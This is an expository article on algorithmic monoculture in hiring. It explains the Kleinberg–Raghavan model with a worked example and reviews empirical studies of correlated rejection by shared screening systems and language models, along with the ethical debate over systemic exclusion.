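# Algorithmic monoculture: when many employers screen people with the same model

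## How a more accurate shared algorithm can lead to worse hires

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share data, a base model or a vendor. In a polyculture, decision-makers use different algorithms or their own separate judgments. Both words come from farming. When a whole region plants one variety of a crop, a disease that can infect one field can infect them all. In 1970 a fungal disease called Southern Corn Leaf Blight spread through American corn fields and caused losses estimated at more than a billion dollars. As Curry (2022) recounts in *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*, observers soon linked the blight to a genetic trait that many hybrid lines had in common. The trait's only advantage was that it made seed cheaper to produce, which was a good reason for any one company to use it.

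In hiring, monoculture comes about mostly when many employers (deployers) buy their screening systems from the same company (a vendor). *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) notes that large firms can write their own software, but many buy it. It cites a 2021 estimate that three-quarters of US employers screen candidates with automated tools, from keyword filters to models that evaluate interview answers. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives the vendor HireVue as an example. By its own 2021 figures, HireVue had 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. Two clients of one vendor may still screen differently, since the vendor may customise its product and each client may weigh the output against other information.

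Employers that don't share a whole algorithm may still adapt the same foundation model, a model that is trained on broad data and that many users then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term and raised the possibility that everything adapted from one base could fail in the same way. Shared data can have a similar effect even without a shared model. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) describe a rare group of qualified people who are missing from a training sample by chance. Every model trained on that sample may reject them, because nothing in the data marks them as qualified. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people will include none of its members about 37% of the time.

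Algorithmic monoculture can harm both employers and applicants. Employers may make worse hires than they would have by judging separately, and applicants may be rejected wherever they apply. Either harm can happen without the other. For example, a market could fill every job with excellent people and still reject the same unlucky applicant everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues study the harm to applicants, which they call outcome homogenization. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies the loss to employers. Its model of two competing firms started the formal study of monoculture.

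### Two firms and one vendor

The corn analogy suggests a trade-off in which the uniform crop does better in normal years but far worse in the year of the blight. Many critics of shared algorithms had reasoned the same way about hiring and credit, treating the shared system as the better one until a shock exposes its flaws. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether a more accurate algorithm can leave its users worse off even without a shock, when it works exactly as it should.

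Their model has two firms, each with one job to fill, and a common pool of candidates. Candidate *i* has a value *xᵢ*, which is the same for both firms but which neither can observe. Each firm therefore chooses to rank candidates using either its own human evaluator, with accuracy θ_H, or the vendor's algorithm, with a higher accuracy θ_A. Greater accuracy means a better top choice on average, and as accuracy grows without limit, the ranking approaches the true order. Human evaluators at different firms make mistakes independently, while firms that use the algorithm receive the same ranking, with the same mistakes.

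The firms then hire in a random order. Each takes the highest-ranked available candidate on its list, and candidates accept whatever offer they get. Social welfare is the sum of the two firms' utilities, which is the total value of the two people hired. This narrow measure leaves out what a job is worth to the person who gets it and gives no weight to the candidates who aren't hired.

Consider the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, it always gets the candidate in second place on the shared list. If it has a ranking of its own, it gets its own top choice unless the other firm has just taken that person. To compare the two, suppose for the moment that both rankings are equally accurate. Write σ for the list that the first firm used and π for a fresh, independent one, with π₁ and π₂ for the values of the candidates in its first and second places. When π and σ have the same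 person on top, the fresh list is worth no more than the old one, since the firm moves down to second place on either. The whole gain comes from the cases where they disagree:

Expected gain from an independent ranking = E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

where 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁) equals one if the top choices differ and zero otherwise.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition for this gain to be positive is a *preference for the first position*:

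E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

In words, the top candidate on a list must be better on average than the runner-up, even when another equally good evaluator preferred somebody else. This is not obvious, because the disagreement means that at least one evaluator is wrong, which is evidence against the top candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate the condition with a committee that has to hire two people. After ranking the pool and hiring its favourite, the committee can either hire the next name on the list or meet again the following day and rank everyone afresh. It should meet again wherever the condition holds.

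They also need a *preference for weaker competition*. A firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. Let σ now come from a more accurate source than τ, and let π be the second firm's own list. The condition is that

E[top of π once σ₁ has gone] < E[top of π once τ₁ has gone]

A careless rival, in other words, leaves better people behind.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does best to adopt the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would be better off if both had kept their human evaluators (Theorem 1). This doesn't happen at every higher level of accuracy, because a sufficiently accurate algorithm is good for everybody.

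The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators and improves it gradually. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own human evaluator, because of the preference for the first position. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm earns the same whether it joins its rival on the algorithm or holds out with a human. The holdout does as well as a firm in an all-human market when it hires first, but worse when it hires second, because it follows a more accurate rival and firms do better against weaker competition. So at this accuracy, a firm in the all-algorithm market earns less than a firm in the all-human market. If the algorithm then improves slightly, each firm does strictly better by adopting it, but firms still earn less than they would if they all used humans.

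Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey because each driver has good reason to take it.

### A worked example

Suppose three candidates, Ada, Ben and Cal, are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. They can be ranked in six ways. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard way to describe noisy orderings, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ⁻ᵈ. Here *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ is the accuracy. Let φ be 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm.

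| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, human | Probability, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Cal | 0 | 0.381 | 0.414 |
| Ada, Cal, Ben | 1 | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| Ben, Ada, Cal | 1 | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| Ben, Cal, Ada | 2 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Cal, Ada, Ben | 2 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Cal, Ben, Ada | 3 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The algorithm is plainly the better judge. It puts Ada on top 60% of the time, against 57% for a human.

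In the market with two human evaluators, the firm that hires first gets Ada with probability 4/7, Ben with 2/7 and Cal with 1/7, for an expected value of 0.714. The second firm's expected value depends on who was hired first. If it was Ada, the second firm's evaluator prefers Ben to Cal with probability 2/3, which gives an expected value of 0.333. The expected value is 0.762 if Ben was hired first and 0.833 if Cal was. The average of these three values, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.527. Each firm is equally likely to hire first or second, so its overall expected value is the average of 0.714 and 0.527, about 0.621.

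If both firms use the algorithm, hiring first is worth 0.739, an improvement. Hiring second is worth exactly 0.5 on average, however accurate the algorithm becomes, because the second firm gets the candidate in the middle of the list, and Ada and Cal are equally likely to land there. The average of 0.739 and 0.5 is about 0.619.

When one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human evaluator, the algorithm user expects a payoff of 0.739 if it hires first. It expects 0.543 if it hires second, because it then chooses from the remaining candidates with a good ranking that is independent of the human's. The firm with the human evaluator expects 0.714 if it hires first and 0.513 if it hires second. The full payoffs are as follows.

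| Expected payoff to a firm | Its rival uses a human | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses a human | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 0.641 | 0.619 |

In either column the algorithm pays more. Each firm adopts it, and both move from 0.621 to 0.619.

The loss is small, about 0.2%, and arises because Ada goes unhired more often under the shared algorithm (12.4% of the time) than under two human evaluators (11.6%). If the algorithm ranks Ada last, neither firm hires her, whereas two human evaluators must each make a separate mistake for her to go unhired. Ben goes unhired slightly less often under the shared algorithm, which offsets only part of the loss from missing Ada.

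The hires are worth the most in total, 1.254, when one firm uses a human evaluator and the other uses the algorithm. The total is 1.241 when each firm uses a human and 1.239 when both use the algorithm. The loss therefore comes from both firms using the algorithm. Repeating the calculation for other accuracies shows that both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only when its φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers to keep its human evaluator. Above it, the shared algorithm is accurate enough to leave both firms better off.

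### How far the result reaches

Whether a more accurate shared algorithm leads to worse hires depends on how evaluators make mistakes. Under the Mallows model, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both conditions hold for any set of candidate values and any human accuracy. They caution that a Mallows evaluator confuses candidates who are adjacent in the true ranking equally often whether the gap between them is huge or trivial, which can make the damage arbitrarily large. Real recruiters presumably find a big gap easier to see than a small one.

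A more natural assumption is that an evaluator sees each candidate's true value plus random error. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result for Gaussian errors (the bell curve) and Laplacian errors (a sharper peak with fatter tails), but only with three candidates. With fifteen candidates and Laplacian errors, they found a case in which the preference for the first position fails, so a firm does better to copy its competitor's list than to consult an equally accurate evaluator of its own. Their paper leaves open whether the Gaussian proof extends to larger pools.

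The preference for weaker competition can also fail. In one of their counterexamples, the candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a more accurate rival differs from a less accurate one only in hiring the candidate worth 2 more often and the candidate worth 0 less often. This helps the firm that hires second, because it more often chooses between a 3 and a 0, who are easier to tell apart than a 3 and a 2.

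The effect disappears in the well-known Plackett-Luce model, where an evaluator builds a ranking by drawing one candidate at a time, and better candidates have better odds at every draw. Once the first candidate is hired, the second name on the list is as good, on average, as the top pick from a fresh evaluation of the remaining candidates. A firm therefore gains nothing from independence and should use the most accurate ranking available, whatever its competitors use.

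When the effect occurs, the losses in the paper are small. With three candidates whose values are drawn from a uniform distribution centred on zero, and Gaussian errors, the firms can lose about 4% of total welfare by sharing the algorithm. With three firms, four candidates and Mallows rankings (accuracy 1.75 for the humans and 2 for the algorithm), each firm gets about 0.551 under the algorithm, compared with about 0.552 under human evaluators.

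Kleinberg and Raghavan also construct an extreme case, in which the best achievable welfare is positive and welfare under monoculture is negative. This is much less bad than it sounds, because values in the model can be net of wages, and subtracting the same wage from every candidate's value changes no firm's choice. Suppose that each hire in the worked example costs 0.62. Two firms with human evaluators then make a combined profit of about 0.0015, and two firms with the algorithm make a combined loss of about 0.0012. The difference between the two markets is the same as it was before wages were subtracted. Percentage differences in this model therefore depend heavily on what is counted as zero value.

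None of these figures comes from an actual employer. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such an effect could persist at a low level without anybody noticing. This is plausible, but it would also make the effect hard to confirm.

### A limit on the loss

The 2021 paper left open how large the loss in welfare could be. A later generalisation of its model has settled much of that question, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026) summarise the answer in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. (Raghavan co-authored the original model and now describes the gap it established as modest.) The general model allows any number of firms, each with one job, and a menu of rankings, some private and some shared. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio between the best total welfare the firms could reach by coordinating and the welfare they get when each chooses for itself. In this model it is at most 2, so welfare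 at equilibrium is at least half of the optimum.

The optimum here is the best combination of the available rankings, which is not the same as hiring the best people. In the worked example, the mixed arrangement is optimal, and the equilibrium achieves nearly 99% of the optimal value.

The bound depends on several assumptions. Candidates' values cannot be negative, since a ratio means little when welfare can fall below zero. Different rankings must make independent errors, unless they are the same shared ranking. Each firm takes the highest available candidate on its list, and has no reason to do otherwise if names and other irrelevant labels carry no information about value. Every ranking must also be *stochastically consistent*, meaning that for any two candidates, and any positions of the others, it is at least as likely to put the better one ahead as the worse one. Mallows rankings and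 rankings with Gaussian or Laplacian errors meet this condition.

In principle, using a shared ranking can halve total welfare. Suppose a great many firms hire from an enormous pool in which only two people have any value, one worth 1 and the other slightly less. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another ranking always places both valuable candidates near enough to the top that the firms, as a group, would hire both if they all used it. But when all its rivals use the first ranking, no firm gains by switching, and the second-best candidate is unlikely to be hired. Total welfare is then close to 1 when it could have been close to 2.

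Consistency is the most doubtful assumption in real hiring, because an evaluator may systematically mark down people from some group. If the rankings can be inconsistent without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The loss grows less with milder bias. For example, if a ranking may put the better of two candidates above the other only half as often as below, the bound rises from 2 to 5.

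Firms in this model can leave the shared ranking whenever a private one would serve them better, which limits the damage. In Peng and Garg's many-firm model, where every firm has to use the common ranking, the gap can be far larger.

A firm that stays with the shared algorithm can still use it differently from its competitors. Baek and colleagues model firms that all see the same scores but can interview only a limited number of applicants. They measure welfare by the number of people hired, not the quality of the hires. If every firm naively interviews the top scorers, they compete for the same few people and waste many interviews. Firms that anticipate this spread out, and one might interview the top and third tenths of applicants but skip the second. When each firm can interview only a very small share of the pool, spreading out multiplies the number of hires by nearly the number of firms,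 and a central planner could hardly do better. But a firm has to know which applicants its competitors are likely to interview. Baek and colleagues calculate that a firm choosing between two pools of applicants could need hundreds of past observations to tell which offers better prospects, so in practice the vendor would have to tell it how many competitors are looking at the same people.

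## What has been measured when systems share data, a base model or a vendor

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model predicts losses for employers. Testing whether shared systems repeatedly reject the same applicants requires data, and researchers first needed a way to measure it. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure in 2022 and tested it in the laboratory. Four of the five later studied repeated rejection across the clients of a real hiring vendor. Meanwhile, other researchers began to study how often large language models, the foundation models behind today's chatbots, make the same mistakes.

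### A ratio for repeated failure

If every system a person deals with fails that person, Bommasani and colleagues call it a systemic failure. Some systemic failures are just bad luck, and inaccurate systems produce more of them than accurate ones. The measure of outcome homogenization therefore compares the observed rate with the rate that luck alone would produce:

Outcome homogenization = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

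Suppose two systems each fail 20% of people. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of people. If both fail the same 10%, the ratio of observed to expected shared failures is 0.10/0.04 = 2.5. Unrelated failures would give a ratio of 1, and a ratio below 1 means that the failures are spread over more people than they would be by chance.

The ratio's maximum depends on how often the systems fail. It can't exceed 5 for two systems that each fail 20% of people, but it can reach 100 for two that each fail 1%. A very high ratio may therefore involve very few people, and ratios are hard to compare between accurate and inaccurate systems.

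A second version of the measure uses the failure rates of groups instead of individual outcomes. Suppose that both systems in the example fail 30% of one half of the population and 10% of the other half. The average of 0.3 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.05, so the group ratio is 0.05 / 0.04, or only 1.25. The rest of the individual ratio of 2.5 comes from the systems failing the same people within each group, which an audit that only compares groups would miss.

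"Failure" can mean a rejection or an error. In the 2022 experiments it always meant a wrong prediction, even one in the person's favour, such as wrongly rating a borrower as a good risk.

### Shared training data

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same data or models will tend to fail the same people. For shared data, they compared models all trained on the same sample of people with models each trained on a separate sample of the same size from the same source. Every model had the same amount of training data, so any difference in homogenization should come from the sharing.

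One dataset covered 1,000 German credit contracts. One model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether the amount exceeded 2,000. A second dataset came from US census surveys of 3.6 million people, with separate models for employment, income relative to the poverty line and health insurance. The researchers tried four learning methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged 25 runs for each sample size.

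Models trained on the same sample usually produced a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were almost identical. The gap in the ratio closed as the samples grew. This makes sense if the gap comes from quirks of a particular sample, such as a rare group of qualified people missing by chance, the example Cohen and colleagues imagine. Large samples from the same population have fewer quirks and are much alike even when drawn separately.

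In the census data, the ratio for individuals was consistently higher than the ratio for racial groups, which stayed close to 1. So the models tended to fail the same people, but race explained little of which people they failed.

### Shared foundation models

The results for foundation models were much less clear-cut. For images, Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images and text from the web. The task was to tell from photographs of celebrities whether someone was wearing earrings or a necklace. They compared models trained from scratch on the photographs with two ways of adapting CLIP. Linear probing leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output, while finetuning adjusts the whole model. The hypothesis predicts the most homogenization for probing, because the probed models share the most, and the least for training from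 scratch.

Instead, the models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, followed by the probed models and then the finetuned ones. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted models from picking up oddities of the celebrity photographs. If so, sharing a foundation model can reduce the harm from sharing a dataset.

The text experiment used the language model RoBERTa, adapted to four tasks such as classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. Linear probing again produced more homogeneous outcomes than finetuning, as predicted. But a third method, which adjusts only 0.08% of the model's parameters, was about as homogeneous as full finetuning, so the number of parameters that systems share is a poor guide to how homogeneous their outcomes will be. The text experiment was also the weaker test, because every system used RoBERTa, so it could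 not show what happens without a shared model. The four datasets also had no people in common, so outcomes could be compared only by gender.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

An employer might ask a large language model to rate a résumé, and different employers might choose models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined how much variety that provides. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

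When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

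If better models converge on the same mistakes, an employer that picks a different developer from its competitors gains less independence than it might expect. But models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and two students who have never met will often choose the same one.

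Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, went back to both leaderboards with a baseline that allows for this. (Garg worked on both papers.) They borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, in which the probability of a correct response is

Pr(model *j* is right on item *i*) = Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*)

Here *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the item is, *aᵢ* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. The method treats each possible answer to a question as an item, so it also accounts for which wrong answers are tempting. Once the baseline included difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

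The same problem affects the homogenization ratio. Suppose half of all people are easy cases that no system gets wrong, and the other half are hard cases that each system independently gets wrong 40% of the time. Each system then fails 20% of people, and any two both fail 8%, so the ratio is 2 even though the systems share no component.

But adjusting for difficulty can hide a real monoculture, because the only evidence of which questions are hard is which ones the models get wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, because the method treated whatever those models got wrong together as difficult. As they added models from other companies, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. The same happened with 40 closely related classifiers trained on census data. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can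 account for any pattern of agreement.

They could not decide whether the models on Helm, which are less varied, form a monoculture. They concluded that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face, because the models there fell into two clusters that matched who had built them more closely than any difference in skill, such as maths or reading.

Adjusting for difficulty matters less to an applicant than to someone studying why models agree. A qualified person with an unusual career may be hard for every model to assess. If all the models reject that person, they get no interview, even if the difficulty of the case explains the agreement rather than something the models share.

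### Language models that read résumés

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and they rated 450 of the pairs by hand. The models' errors were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of that correlation may come from the method, which defined an error as the model's rating minus the human one. Whenever the human rating was off, every model appeared to make the same mistake.

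They then simulated a market in which every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. They measured systemic rejection, which occurs when every system that assesses a person's applications rejects them. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, the figure was about 20%. If they all used the same model, it would be 75%, since every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of the 20% were presumably poor fits for the job, and the simulation doesn't separate them from good applicants whom the models wrongly ranked low.

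The simulations also bear on the harm to employers. In a smaller market of 15 firms and 30 applicants with human ratings, the best-rated applicants were least likely to find a job when all firms used the same randomly chosen language model. They were more likely to find one when each firm chose its own model at random. This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument for variety, since the models were equally accurate on average in both cases. But firms did best with the latest model from each of five developers. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

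In a broader test, *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) gave 50 language models six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but it was rare for someone to have no way to get a favourable decision from any of them. Even with a single model, rewording the prompt changed some of the predictions. The 20% in the résumé simulation may be higher partly because the simulated firms were so selective. When each firm rejects three-quarters of its applicants, even moderately similar rankings leave many people rejected by every firm.

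### One vendor and 156 employers

Unlike the work above, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows real applicants from one employer to the next. The vendor pymetrics made this possible by sharing its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, a position's classifier did not recommend 42% of applicants. These were small classifiers, not foundation models.

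The classifiers still had a lot in common. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once carried those results into every application during that time. The researchers also found 42 classifiers that were each used by more than one employer, but few people applied to two employers that shared one. Most of the repeated rejection in the data therefore comes from different classifiers scoring the same game results.

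To judge how much repeated rejection is too much, Bommasani and colleagues calculate a baseline of independence, the rate of systemic rejection expected if each position's decisions were statistically independent of the others'. For a person who applied to three positions, the baseline is the product of the three positions' rejection rates. In effect, this compares one person who applies three times with three random strangers who apply once each.

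Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from pymetrics, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. For a sense of scale, if each position independently turned away half of its applicants, about 6% of people who applied to four positions would be turned away from all of them, as would about 0.1% of those who applied to ten.

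The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure is more reliable, since 35,712 people applied to four positions. But 84% of applicants appear in the records only once, so they provide no evidence about repeated rejection.

The study also looked for adverse impact, which under US guidelines means that a group's selection rate is significantly lower than the rate for the most-selected group and less than four-fifths of it. No racial group fell below the four-fifths threshold in the pooled data, but when the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%.

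Pymetrics could check whether the people it turned down would have done better by applying more widely. A classifier always gives the same result for the same game play, so the company could run its models for positions that people had never applied for. It ran 495 models on 939 randomly chosen applicants. No applicant was rejected by every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52.

The researchers also simulated smaller searches, since nobody applies for 495 jobs. Each person applied to positions drawn at random from those that had attracted similar applicants, meaning people who had applied to at least one of the same positions. Systemic rejection fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 under independence. The figure of 25 depends on the few people with the fewest recommendations, because 0.1% of 939 is less than one person. The applicant with only 52 recommendations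 would have about a 6% chance of failing 25 times in a row if the positions were drawn at random from all 495.

### Whether the vendor is the cause

The excess over the baseline is real, but it could have arisen without a shared vendor. The baseline accounts for how selective each position is but not for how strong each applicant is. Suppose every employer judges independently, but 11.5% of applicants are weak enough that any employer rejects them 90% of the time, while the rest are rejected 41% of the time. The overall rejection rate is then 47%, and the baseline predicts that about 5% of people who apply to four positions will be rejected from all of them, as will 0.05% of those who apply to ten. The actual rates in this hypothetical market would be 10% and 4%, the same as at pymetrics. The numbers were chosen to match those results, but they show that differences between applicants could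 produce the whole pattern.

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicant quality and acknowledge that this affects their finding on homogenization. They compare their results with an experiment by economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, the baseline predicted systemic rejection well. For example, 29% of those who applied to four companies heard back from none, against a predicted 33%. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess systemic rejection at pymetrics may be distinctive of screening by one provider.

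The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. The economists invented the applicants and designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so that employers' responses would reveal discrimination. With no weak applicants in the pool, employers had little reason to reject the same people, so we would expect their decisions to be close to independent. Bommasani and colleagues also counted résumés as the same applicant if they shared a name, race, gender and a few other features, although other details could differ. A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors.

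It is also uncertain how a missing recommendation affected the applicant, because the records include pymetrics' advice but not the employers' decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, which is plausible when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. But they cite research on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the people ranked in the bottom half. The records also omit applications to employers that didn't use pymetrics, so a person with four rejections in the data may have had interviews elsewhere.

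The adverse-impact findings don't depend on applicant quality in the same way, since a large enough gap in selection rates can justify an investigation by itself. But they don't show that monoculture caused the gap, because a single employer using its own classifier could also have produced it.

It is also unclear whether the results carry over to newer tools. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues point out in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* that vendors are now building these on language models and agents. A language model that reads résumés doesn't depend on how an applicant played games one afternoon, but it may still lead to the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found, even when employers buy from different vendors.

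## Does shared screening leave more people without jobs?

The pymetrics records show systemic rejection, but critics of monoculture fear something worse: systemic exclusion, or ending up with no job at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many employers adopt the same screening tool, or tools that judge alike.
2. These tools reject the same people at every employer.
3. Those people have nowhere else to go, so they end up jobless.
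4. A system that does this to them wrongs them.

Measurements like those at pymetrics can help show that tools reject the same people. Whether those people then stay jobless depends on how the labour market works, and whether anyone has wronged them is a moral question.

### Why repeated rejection might be wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman made the moral case against shared screening in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They begin by conceding that a single arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces has a poor way of finding good staff, but employers don't owe applicants an efficient search. A manager who rejects people for their race does wrong them, but because the rule is discriminatory, not because it is arbitrary.

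Software can pick up rules as silly as the one about shoelaces. If the few graduates of Williams College in a training set happened to be terrible employees, a model might learn to reject everyone who went there. Those graduates lose one opportunity if a single employer uses the model, but they are shut out of much of working life if most employers do. Creel and Hellman think a loss that large needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that predicts good work may not be justified, since its accuracy shows only that rejecting these people benefits the firms. The people rejected need not share a race or gender, so a tool could pass the standard fairness tests and still cause this harm.

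Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to screening. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model picks out all of them except Juan, and another picks out all except Alice. The two models are equally accurate, so employers can choose between them at random for each decision without losing accuracy, and neither Juan nor Alice is bound to be rejected everywhere.

In an unpublished manuscript summarised by Hedden and Raghavan, Creel has since based the argument on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that, roughly, an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. On this version, people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion and not just move it to somebody else. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to randomise. In the abstract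 of a talk, *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel (2025) raises the question of whether the unfairness depends on a correlation with bias. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel argues in the manuscript that the unfairness is more than discrimination.

The alternative must not simply exclude different people, and a lot depends on this condition. If randomising leaves just as many people jobless, the ones who would have had jobs under shared screening could object to randomising too.

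### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture leaves no more people jobless than polyculture does. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, even if both use the same ranking, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the second firm's list. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs and every job gets filled, ten people go without, however the firms choose. This doesn't contradict Raghavan's earlier model with Kleinberg, which concerned the harm to firms.

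They take this point from Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), which models a market with many firms and applicants. A small example shows why the contrary intuition is wrong. Suppose two firms each hire one of Ada, Ben and Cal, and every ranking of the three is equally likely.

If the firms share a ranking, Cal is left without a job in the 2 of 6 possible rankings that put him last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. Cal is left without a job in the 6 pairs where the first firm hires Ada (2 of its 6 rankings) and the second prefers Ben to Cal (3 of its 6). The same happens in another 6 pairs, where the first firm hires Ben and the second prefers Ada to Cal. That makes 12 of 36, so Cal's risk is one third whether or not the firms share a ranking.

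When the firms rank separately, Cal can go jobless even if they don't both put him last. He goes jobless in 12 of the 36 pairs of rankings, and both firms put him last in only 4 of those. For example, he can be second on both lists and still go jobless if one firm ranks Ada first and the other ranks Ben first.

The reply still holds if firms hire everyone who reaches a pass mark, provided that the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose that scores are pure chance and that each of two firms passes half of the applicants. Three-quarters of applicants pass somewhere if the firms score separately, compared with only half if they share a score, but hiring all of them would take more jobs. If there are jobs for only half of the applicants, firms with separate scores have to raise the pass mark until each passes about 29%. Peng and Garg prove that, in their model, the pass mark that exactly fills the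 jobs is always lower under monoculture.

The high rates of systemic rejection in Kim and colleagues' résumé simulation likewise depended on each firm interviewing a fixed share of applicants. In another simulation, they had 30 firms fill one job each from 60 applicants, so 30 people went jobless whichever models the firms used. Applicants who found jobs liked them better, on average, when all the firms used the same model. Peng and Garg's theory predicts this, because an applicant who impresses one firm impresses them all and can choose among offers.

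Monoculture can still be bad for particular people. In Peng and Garg's model, a strong applicant may end up without a job because of one bad score, whereas separate evaluations would have given them more chances. Some applicants are more likely to get their first choice under monoculture but also more likely to get nothing. Sending more applications also helps less. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model. This reduces the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere, but it also makes applying elsewhere less useful to someone the model has scored too low.

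### Who goes without

Even if monoculture doesn't change how many people are jobless, it might concentrate joblessness in one social group. With 100 candidates and 90 firms, a shared algorithm shuts out a group of ten if it ranks them all at the bottom. It seems much less likely that 90 separate algorithms would all do this. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the ten can be left jobless without every algorithm ranking them at the bottom, just as Cal could be left jobless without both firms ranking Cal last. If we know nothing about the algorithms and treat their rankings as random, any given ten people have about a 1 in 17 trillion chance of being the ten left jobless under either system.

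The answer changes if we know how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to shut a group out, while polyculture may not. Monoculture can't shut out a whole group if no algorithm is that biased, but polyculture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan think none of these assumptions is obviously the most realistic. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

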